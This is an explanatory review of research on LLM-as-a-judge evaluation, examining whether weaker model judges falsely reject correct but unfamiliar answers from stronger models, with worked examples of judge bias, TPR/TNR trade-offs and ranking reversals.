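# Do weaker judges penalize correct but unfamiliar answers from stronger models?

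## What would it mean for a judge to penalize an unfamiliar correct answer?

"LLM-as-a-judge" is the usual name for a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. Developers use these judges to compare models on tests, to pick the best of several attempts at a task, and to provide the reward for training a new model. People also do this work, so "judge" here means any model or person that scores or accepts answers written by a model, called the judged model.

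The move from human graders to model graders is mostly due to cost. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two older options. Experts read closely, but they are expensive and inconsistent. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text. A model judge is meant to read almost as well as an expert for little more than the cost of an automatic measure.

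The problem arises when the judged model is better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that people most need cheap grading when a new model comes out, and that this model is probably better than the judge in some ways. From here on, a judge is weaker if it would answer fewer of the questions correctly than the model it judges. The same problem arises in training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that a program can check a final number or run code against tests, but that creative writing, open questions and long agent tasks often allow several valid outcomes. They add that as tasks approach expert difficulty, human graders may need a model's help to find the errors.

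Weaker judges are common and will become more common. Such a judge might reject a correct answer because it is unlike anything the judge would have written.

### How judges grade

In the simplest form of grading, a judge reads a question and one answer, then returns "correct" or "incorrect", or a mark on a scale. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small models this way and also showed each judge a reference answer, which the testers take as correct. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, gave their judges research-level mathematics and no reference. Each judge wrote a critique and then a mark from 1 to 10. Having a reference matters a good deal for a weaker judge, because it then only has to compare two answers rather than work out for itself whether the answer is right.

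A judge can also choose between two answers to the same question, sometimes with the option of a tie. Its choices across many questions give a win rate. The judge errs when it prefers a wrong answer to a correct one, or a worse answer to a better one. A preference alone does not show that either answer is correct.

The last form replaces the verdict with a score based on the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several rewards of this type. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability (or its logarithm, or an average over the tokens) of the reference answer given that reasoning. For long free-form answers, the probability of an exact match with the reference is tiny, so reasoning that leads to the same answer in other words may earn little reward. Some benchmarks use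 a separate model for scoring. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026), for example, uses one whose weights stay fixed. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a given model, is also a score of this kind.

An ordinary judge has a probability distribution over the marks it could give. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes how standard judges keep only the most probable score token and discard the rest of this distribution, which produces many ties between complex solutions. Likelihood scoring uses a different probability, the one the judge assigns to the text itself. A judge could assign a text a very low probability and still put nearly all of its probability for the mark on "correct".

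### False rejections and false acceptances

A judge that marks answers correct or wrong can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7.

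| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 (false acceptances) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge has thrown out six correct answers, and the model still scores 66 when it deserves 60. An inflated score is therefore no evidence that false rejections are absent. Dorner and colleagues give the general formula. If b is the model's true accuracy, then

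judge bias = (1 − TNR)(1 − b) − (1 − TPR)b

where judge bias is the score the judge gives minus the score the model deserves. The first term counts false acceptances and the second counts false rejections. In the example it comes to 0.12 − 0.06, or six points in the model's favour.

If the same judge grades a better model, one that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, it wrongly rejects nine answers and wrongly accepts three. The model therefore scores 84, six points below its true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a judge with these same two rates and finds that it overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 0.75 and understates it when the true value is above 0.75. The real gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap between their judged scores is 18.

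The stronger model loses points and the weaker model gains them, even though the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. This happens because the stronger model has more correct answers for the judge to wrongly reject and fewer wrong answers for it to wrongly accept. The result looks much like a penalty for unfamiliar answers, so a low score for a strong model is, on its own, almost no evidence that the judge penalizes unfamiliarity.

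Agreement rates do not help much either. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's bias can be as large as its error rate, in either direction. The judge in the table agrees with the truth on 82 of 100 answers. Its 18 errors could all be false rejections, which would put the score at 42, or all false acceptances, which would put it at 78.

Real judges differ widely in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that one model judge had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also reports that a reward model (a model trained to output a score) accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a calibration test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The two errors also seem to have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other. *Debate Helps Weak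 Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces most false acceptances on one set of puzzles to judges that adopted the proposed rule without checking it against the problem. It treats false rejections as a separate failure, in which a judge does the wrong work rather than too little.

The formula is further complicated because a judge's TPR and TNR can depend on which model it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge and 11.5 points behind when Gemma 4 31B was. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers than in Qwen's. So a judge can treat two models' answers differently enough to reverse a comparison. Unfamiliarity is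 not the obvious reason here, since Gemma 4 comes from the same family as the model it underrated.

### Unfamiliar wording, method and conclusion

An answer is unfamiliar to a judge when the judge would rarely produce its wording, its method or its conclusion.

A correct answer may differ from the reference only in how it is written. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings may reject one when the answer key has the other. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Those checkers follow fixed rules, whereas a language model is more likely to identify the two forms as equal. The figures therefore illustrate the error but don't measure how often model judges make it.

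**Method.** *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that a model judge rejected two proofs because they reused one pattern of reasoning several times. The strategy is valid, but the judge required a more explicit statement of the analogy. This case is close to a problem of wording, since the judge might have accepted a fuller write-up of the same argument. The paper's manual check found 13 errors by that judge, of which ten were false acceptances and three were false rejections.

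A correct answer can be unfamiliar because it reaches a conclusion the judge didn't expect. One problem in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test on research mathematics, concerned a false statement, and every submission solved it by giving a counterexample. A judge that would have tried to prove the statement might well have treated the counterexample as a mistake.

Grading rules differ in how they handle these cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, instructs the judge to match the steps of a different but valid method to the equivalent points of the marking scheme and give credit for them. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for marking competition proofs, also allows alternative steps, but only if they do not contradict key facts in the reference solution. This rule is sensible when the reference is right, but when the reference is wrong, it gives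 the judge a reason to reject a correct conclusion. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical physics, is the most generous of the three. It accepts different notation and different valid derivations, and when an answer disagrees with the reference, the graders check both against the question.

### The hypothesis in testable form

The claim can now take a form that evidence could refute: *among correct answers of equal quality, acceptance falls as unfamiliarity to the judge rises, and it falls more for weaker judges.*

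Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A judge's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if the probability also depends on another property of the answer, such as its format. The hypothesis is that false rejections are systematic and depend on how unfamiliar the answer is.

A weaker judge can reject more correct answers than a stronger judge without penalizing unfamiliarity more. Suppose the stronger judge accepts 97% of familiar correct answers and 92% of unfamiliar ones, a drop of 5 points. If the weaker judge accepts 95% and 75%, its drop is 20 points, so it rejects more correct answers and also penalizes unfamiliarity more. If it accepts 80% and 75%, it still rejects more correct answers, but its drop is the same 5 points as the stronger judge's.

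A weaker judge gets more questions wrong, so there are more correct conclusions that it would rarely reach itself. It could therefore wrongly reject more of these unfamiliar conclusions even if its drop were no steeper than a stronger judge's. A study that only counts rejections would not separate the effect of a steeper drop from the effect of meeting more unfamiliar conclusions.

A test for this penalty has to hold correctness fixed, because unusual answers are also wrong more often. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many attempts, relies on this. Suppose 80 of 100 familiar answers are correct, but only 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones are. The judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, applied to both groups without regard to familiarity, would accept 78 familiar answers and 54 unfamiliar ones. The 24-point gap arises because more of the unfamiliar answers are wrong. Measuring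 self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers by others, requires the same control.

Laddha and colleagues come close to observing the effect directly. On competition mathematics, their best small judges occasionally rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. But the researchers don't report how often this happened, or how often the judges rejected correct solutions in standard form. Roughly 60–65% of the judges' errors were false acceptances.

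A judge can also reject an odd-looking correct answer for reasons other than unfamiliarity. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that gave near-zero marks to some responses whose final proof was fully correct, because they began with a failed attempt and then started again. Human graders marked only the final argument. The automatic grader was penalizing a real error that the model had already abandoned, and a judge could make the same mistake with a proof it knew well.

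It is harder to ensure that answers are equally good than that they are all correct. Son and colleagues had people check every solution in their set, so we can be confident about which ones are correct. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the expert's own correct solution scored above the average for wrong solutions only 48.57% of the time, while the average for correct solutions did so 81.43% of the time. Son and colleagues attribute the shortfall to style, saying that experts often write tersely and from intuition, and that judges can give too much weight to length and standard formatting.

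The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but two other explanations are possible. Some of the expert solutions were brief sketches or pointers to outside results, so the judge may have marked them down for being incomplete. Also, a single solution's score is noisier than an average over several, which would lower the expert's win rate even if the judge rated both kinds of correct solution equally on average.

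## Do judges reject more correct answers when they cannot solve the problem themselves?

A judge with no reference answer may try to solve the problem itself. If it gets the wrong answer, it may reject a correct one because the two don't match.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, looked for this pattern with 15 language models released in 2024 and 2025. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model answered questions and judged answers, including its own. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 problems in verbal and scientific reasoning.

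Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times, and the share of correct answers across all models measured the problem's difficulty. The judges then graded eight of each model's answers to each problem, chosen so that four were correct and four were wrong if the model had produced enough of both. A judge saw the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

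Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems: the share of correct answers they accepted (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, across subject areas and model families. The share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) showed no clear trend. The TPR pattern also held for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, for a judge with 235 billion parameters, and under two other sets of instructions.

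That is only indirect evidence that judges reject more correct answers to problems they can't solve, because difficulty here is an average over 15 models. A judge will usually fail to solve a problem that most of those models can't solve. Zhou and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Krumdick and colleagues' *No Free Labels* (2025), which found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself.

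Some of the fall in TPR may also reflect good judging. The experiment scored answers only by their final result, and a model can reach the right result by faulty reasoning. Such answers probably make up a larger share of the correct ones on problems that models rarely solve. Judges were instructed to identify any mistakes in the response, so a judge that rejected one of these answers for its faulty reasoning would be following its instructions, but the experiment would count this as a false rejection.

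### How a judge's own wrong answer leads to a false rejection

Zhou and colleagues use what judges write before their verdicts to explain the fall in TPR. The judge starts to solve the problem itself without being asked. On a hard problem, it often gets a wrong answer. It then treats the difference between its answer and the model's as the model's mistake, and rejects a correct answer.

One of their examples is a probability puzzle. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3.

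Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 1/3. GPT-4o was the judge. It agreed that Bob had six balls to choose from and that two of them were favourable, but then decided that he had to return one specific ball, gave 1/5 as the correct answer, and rejected 1/3. (One ball out of six would be 1/6, so the judge's answer does not follow even from its own mistake.)

The judge, GPT-4o, is a far stronger model than Qwen2.5-3B in general, but it failed on this problem, which the 15 models solved in 7.5% of their attempts. A weaker judge will more often have to judge answers to problems it cannot solve.

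In a second example, the text states that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and the question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key lists "uncertain", presumably because nothing in the text rules out a mammal that is also a reptile. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, called its reasoning mostly correct but said the answer should be "no". Most people would also say "no", and "uncertain" is right only under the rules of the exercise.

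To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level. It checked whether the judge had written its own solution and, if so, whether that solution contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections included a mistaken solution by the judge.

This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but 39.1% is a rough estimate of its importance. It comes from a single judge, and the labelling counted even a partial or implied solution as a solution. More importantly, the analysis covers only the rejections. If GPT-4o made similar mistakes in many of the verdicts where it accepted a correct answer, the mistakes would explain less about the rejections than they seem to.

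About 61% of the false rejections on hard problems showed no such mistake, so judges must have other reasons for rejecting correct answers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Some judges added requirements that were not in the task or assumed a stricter input format. Others objected that the code was slow, though speed was not required, or that it was hard to read. A judge could reject a program for any of these reasons even if it could write a correct one itself. Laddha and colleagues found another cause on general reasoning questions, where judges misread how the correct answer depended on its context.

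A judge that accepts only answers that match its own can do worse than random guessing. If a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is 0. When the model is also wrong, the judge picks the same wrong option about half the time and accepts the answer, so its TNR is 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why their judges fell below chance on the hardest reasoning problems, many of which have three options. With ten options, the same judge would have a TNR of 8/9 and a balanced accuracy of 0.44. This kind of grading can also rank a better model below a worse one.

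### Stronger models' answers

Zhou and colleagues compared the judged models directly and found that false rejections became slightly less common as the judged model got stronger, contrary to what the results so far might suggest. Most judges accepted more than 70% of correct answers from every model, and TPR rose slightly towards 100% with the judged model's strength, while TNR fell sharply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of wrong answers from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

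Harder problems probably lower TPR because the judge's own answer is more often wrong. Stronger models don't have this effect because the correct result for a given problem is the same whichever model gives it, so a judge with a wrong answer disagrees with all of them. Changing the model mostly changes how clear and coherent the solution is. Judges already accept most correct answers, so greater clarity can't raise TPR much, but it can make judges accept wrong answers far more often.

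The kinds of mistakes models make support this account. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these flaws in answers from stronger models. In one problem, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two primes, each picked at random from the first six, have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even, a contradiction the judge caught. Stronger models tend to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction for the judge to find.

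Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, which also shows that judges do not simply solve each problem and compare answers. Open-ended mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so two models that err independently will rarely agree, and a judge that relied on its own answer would reject almost every wrong one. Qwen2.5-72B must usually have followed the argument it was given, unless the two models were making the same mistakes.

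But the comparison behind the rise in TPR leaves out the most important case, correct answers to problems that the stronger model can solve but the judge never does. Some weak models never solved the hardest problems, so they had no correct answers there for a judge to accept or reject. To compare all models on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues calculated TPR only for problems that every model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. The judges were the same 15 models, so every judge had also solved each of these problems at least once.

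The restriction probably matters most in mathematics. A model that guesses at random among ten options has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts, so the restriction should exclude few multiple-choice questions. But a model is unlikely to guess the right number for an olympiad problem it does not understand.

The control also hides an effect that matters in ordinary use, where stronger models solve more of the hard problems. Suppose a weak model solves 50 easy problems and 5 hard ones, and the judge accepts 47 and 3 of these answers. A strong model solves the same 50 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and the judge accepts 48 and 30. The judge accepts a larger share of the strong model's correct answers at each level of difficulty, but a smaller share overall (87%, against 91% for the weak model). Both of the patterns that Zhou and colleagues found could therefore hold even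 if judges reject a larger share of the stronger model's correct answers overall.

The fall in TNR can then conceal the loss. The judge in the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, scored a model at 84 when its true score was 90. If the TNR for that model is only 0.17, the score is about 89, because the judge still rejects nine correct answers but also accepts about eight wrong ones.

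### Judges that accept almost everything

Other studies find that some judges rarely reject correct answers because they rarely reject any answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Each model wrote feedback to help the student fix the program, and all 14 then judged one another's feedback. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models.

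Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so failing to reject it has little effect on a judge's overall agreement with the experts. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, while one that accepted everything would agree on about 92.5%.

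Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepting the least valid feedback (83.8%). In 100 typical items, of which seven or eight are invalid, it would catch about four invalid items and wrongly reject 15 valid ones. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would catch two and wrongly reject four. Jain and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as excellent at writing feedback, so here a strong model made more false rejections than weaker ones.

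However, the study is not a good test of judges that cannot solve the problem themselves, because the programs came from introductory assignments and the judges had the problem description and the test cases. The experts also counted feedback as valid if it merely explained the code or suggested an improvement, which left the judges few grounds to reject it.

The worst single judge got a model's score wrong by as much as 17.6 points. A majority vote among the 14 judges reduced this largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and mismatched verdicts. But the vote still had a TNR of only 19.2%. One likely reason is that judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. Jain and colleagues raised TNR to 30.9%, while keeping TPR at 95.5%, by rejecting any feedback that at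 least four judges had rejected. They reduced the largest error in a model's score to 1.2 points by estimating each judge's TPR and TNR from the experts' marks and using these rates to correct the scores. The correction assumes that a judge has the same TPR and TNR for every model. This worked for six models whose feedback was valid 86.5% to 95.4% of the time, but it would be risky for a much stronger model, given how far TNR fell in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

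*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems required a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without stating and applying it properly. Then 29 models marked the same steps.

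As the judges got weaker, TPR rose towards 100% and TNR fell towards zero. Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average of these rates, from which one can work out the rates themselves:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

Llama-3.3-70B made far fewer false rejections than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also accepted 90% of the wrong steps, so its fewer false rejections are not good evidence that it is better at recognizing correct mathematics.

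Results on simpler tasks show the opposite. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that larger judges consistently made fewer false rejections. The difference may be due to the tasks. Most of these benchmarks have a single final answer, so a judge that solves the problem poorly will often get a different answer and reject the correct one. A judge checking a step in a proof has no number to compare, so it accepts the step if it can't find a fault. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it were true in general. The judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

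The mix of errors changes again when judges have a reference answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark answers to trivia questions against a list of accepted answers. Weaker judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers than stronger judges did, and rejected far fewer wrong ones. The judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections than false acceptances.

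One result in *Hard2Verify* does look like a penalty on a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.09% of those in GPT-5's, and GPT-5 had produced more fully correct solutions. But the comparison does not control for difficulty. GPT-5 may have more correct steps on the hardest problems, where any judge would reject more of them. Gemini may also favour its own work.

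### Is checking easier than solving?

If checking an answer were much easier than finding it, a weaker judge might not need to solve the problem itself. The evidence looks contradictory. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Pandit and colleagues found that models usually checked olympiad solutions more successfully than they wrote them, and concluded that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they judge.

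Their comparison can make checking appear easier than solving even when a model misses most of its mistakes. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that the model got right with the share that it later judged correctly. Suppose six of a solution's ten steps are correct. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the mathematicians on six, which matches the model's success rate at writing them. If the judge also catches one of the four mistakes, it scores seven out of ten, which is higher than the model's score for solving, despite missing the other three. Each model also judged only its own solutions here, so the result doesn't show whether a weaker model could check a stronger one's proof.

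The result in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* is surprising because a model that solves 90% of multiple-choice questions could check answers with at least 90% accuracy by solving each question and comparing. If it does worse, seeing a proposed answer has stopped it from using what it knows. The errors fit this explanation, since the models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit marking criteria improved their accuracy.

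The type of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes a few simple comparisons, even though filling it in can take a long search. To confirm the answer to a factual question, however, a judge needs much the same knowledge that it would need to answer the question itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a partial exception. In its experiments with invented facts, models could check facts better than they could produce them, but only after a certain amount of exposure to those facts in training.

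A judge that doesn't know a fact therefore has little basis for assessing it when a stronger model states it. It may reject the answer because it believes something else, or accept it because it sounds plausible. The studies of lenient judges suggest that acceptance is common, but they mostly used other kinds of tasks.

Better solvers tend to be better judges, but this advantage mostly disappeared on hard mathematics. On problems of medium difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between how well a model solves problems and its balanced accuracy as a judge. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as judges. Replacing a weaker judge with a somewhat stronger one may therefore help little on hard problems, where a weaker judge is most worrying. However, balanced accuracy combines both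 kinds of error, so the better solver might still reject fewer correct answers while accepting more incorrect ones.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Developers often train a model to judge answers, using examples from the models available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how well such a judge grades answers from newer, stronger models. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems on a single attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Using every combination of three base models and three training methods, they then trained nine judges on the weak group's answers and nine on the strong group's.

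In each test, a judge saw two answers by the same model to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and chose which was better. All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Judges apparently do better on the kind of answer they have seen in training. Of the nine judges trained on stronger models' answers, eight did worse on weaker models' answers. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this result. Stronger models' answers may be harder to judge, because their mistakes are less obvious and a problem on which a strong model sometimes fails is likely to be hard, but then these judges should have found the weaker models' answers easy. This is the best evidence among these studies that familiarity matters apart from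 difficulty, although the experiment doesn't separate familiar wording from familiar methods.

It also can't show that judges became more likely to reject correct answers. Suppose a judge would rate the correct answer 7 and the wrong one 5, and so chooses correctly. With a stronger model's answers, it might underrate the correct one at 4 or overrate the wrong one at 8. Either way it chooses the wrong answer, and its accuracy falls by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues' results make the second explanation more likely, since TNR fell so much for stronger models while TPR did not. To find out, the researchers would have to show the same judges one answer at a time and count the two errors separately.

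## Why can scoring by a weaker judge's own answers reverse a ranking?

Using a model as a judge takes the least compute when the judge answers every question once and its answers serve as the answer key. Each judged model then gets a point whenever its answer matches the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can rank models in exactly the wrong order. If each question has two possible answers, such as true or false, and the judged models are right on every question the judge gets right, a more accurate model always gets a lower score.

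Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the judge is right (accepted) | 80 | 80 |
| Correct answers where the judge is wrong (rejected) | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong answers where the judge is wrong (accepted) | 15 | 5 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |
| Score from the judge's answers | 95 | 85 |
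| Judge bias | +10 | −10 |

The models differ only on the 20 questions where the key is wrong. On these, a model gets a point only if it answers incorrectly, because each question has two options and the wrong one is in the key. B's ten extra correct answers therefore lower its score by ten points.

The proof is the same calculation in general form. A model that meets the condition agrees with the judge wherever the judge is right, and also wherever the model itself is wrong, so

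score from the judge's answers = judge's accuracy + (1 − model's true accuracy)

A perfect model would score 80 here, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100.

The judge is right about 80 of 100 answers from each model, so its agreement with the truth doesn't reveal the reversal. Dorner and colleagues calculate that an agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only if the two models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 40 points for this judge. The best models often differ by only a few points, and ranking them reliably would take agreement above 99%, unless one knows more about the judge's errors.

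The judge rejects every correct conclusion that it did not reach itself. Unfamiliar wording and methods don't affect the score, because the judge never reads an explanation.

### When the order survives

B outperforms A only on questions the judge gets wrong, because both models are right on the other 80 by assumption. If the models also make mistakes on those 80, the better model can gain points there.

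Suppose each model's mistakes are independent of the judge's. A is right on 68 of the 80 questions the judge gets right and 17 of the 20 it gets wrong, so its true score is still 85. B is right on 76 and 19, so its true score is 95. A now matches the judge on 71 questions and B on 77. The ranking is correct, but both scores are far too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to six.

Dorner and colleagues show the same effect with a simulated judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The judge gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, yet it kept the ranking of models almost intact. A judge with fewer errors can rank models less accurately if its errors are on the questions that distinguish them.

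Real models probably lie between these two cases. Dorner and colleagues cite Mania and Sra, who observed that a more accurate classifier is mostly right wherever a less accurate one is right.

The number of options also matters, because with four options a model and its judge can both be wrong and still disagree. Take the original A and B, and suppose each repeats the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. A scores 80 + 9 = 89 and B scores 80 + 3 = 83, so the order is still reversed, but by only six points. If neither ever repeated the judge's wrong answers, both would score 80. If B repeated them on all five of the questions that it and the judge got wrong, and A on only three of its 15, B would score 85 and A 83, which is the correct order. The 60% figure is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports it as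 the average among 71 models on four-option questions.

A judge may change its verdict after reading the argument, which the proposition does not allow for. Suppose the judge still accepts all 80 correct answers on the questions it can solve. On the other 20, it accepts 70% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A scores 80 + 3.5 + 9 = 92.5 and B scores 80 + 10.5 + 3 = 93.5, so B is narrowly ahead again.

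If the judge treats both models alike, B scores higher whenever, on the questions the judge would get wrong itself, it accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Being easy to persuade is not enough, because a judge that accepts every argument gives both models 100. The condition may not hold on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues' judges did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning problems, which means they accepted a smaller share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

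### Rankings of real models

Dorner and colleagues illustrate the reversal on MMLU, where their judge, GPT-4, is 84% accurate. They used GPT-4's answers to score Claude Sonnet and several fictitious models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Each correction gains a point if GPT-4 was right on that question, but loses one if GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude. The resulting ranking was badly distorted, even though every fictitious model was better than Claude.

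For a more realistic case, they used Llama-3 70B (79% accurate) to score the top ten models on a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The order changed a great deal, though it did not fully reverse. These models are old, and the two cases show what can happen without estimating how often it happens with current judges.

Kim and colleagues looked for the pattern on a larger scale, using the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. This brings the scores closer together, which can reverse the order of two models separated by a small gap while preserving the order of two separated by a large one. Strong models with similar scores are therefore the most likely to be misranked.

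Judges that read the answers can also reverse a ranking, either by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. In Fiedler's comparison on biology questions, Mistral Large ranked Gemma 3 below the less accurate Qwen 2.5, mostly because of false rejections. It rejected wrong answers at similar rates for both models (35% and 40%), but it accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. False rejections lowered Gemma's score by roughly 19 points and Qwen's by about one.

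Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. Fiedler removed the letter of the final answer and asked the judge whether the remaining reasoning was accurate and sufficient, so a correct answer with too little reasoning could fail. There is also no sign that the judge was weaker than the two small models it graded.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers without a reference. It scored Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although the two models had answered 41% and 51% of the same questions correctly in multiple-choice form. False acceptances must explain much of this reversal. If the multiple-choice figures are close to the models' accuracy in free text, the judge accepted at least half of the smaller model's wrong answers. Goel and colleagues find that judges favour models whose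 mistakes resemble their own.

Other studies have found judges that rank models well. *CoEval* (2026) had a panel of judges rank 13 models on science questions and reasoning without any true labels. It compared the result with the true order using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for a complete reversal. Averaging the judges' scores gave a correlation of 0.88. Giving less weight to uninformative questions and to judges that disagreed with the panel raised this to 0.95. But the models ranged from GPT-4o down to one with a billion parameters, so most of the gaps in ability were probably too large for judge bias to reverse. The weighting could also reduce the influence of a judge that was the only one to recognize a correct answer.

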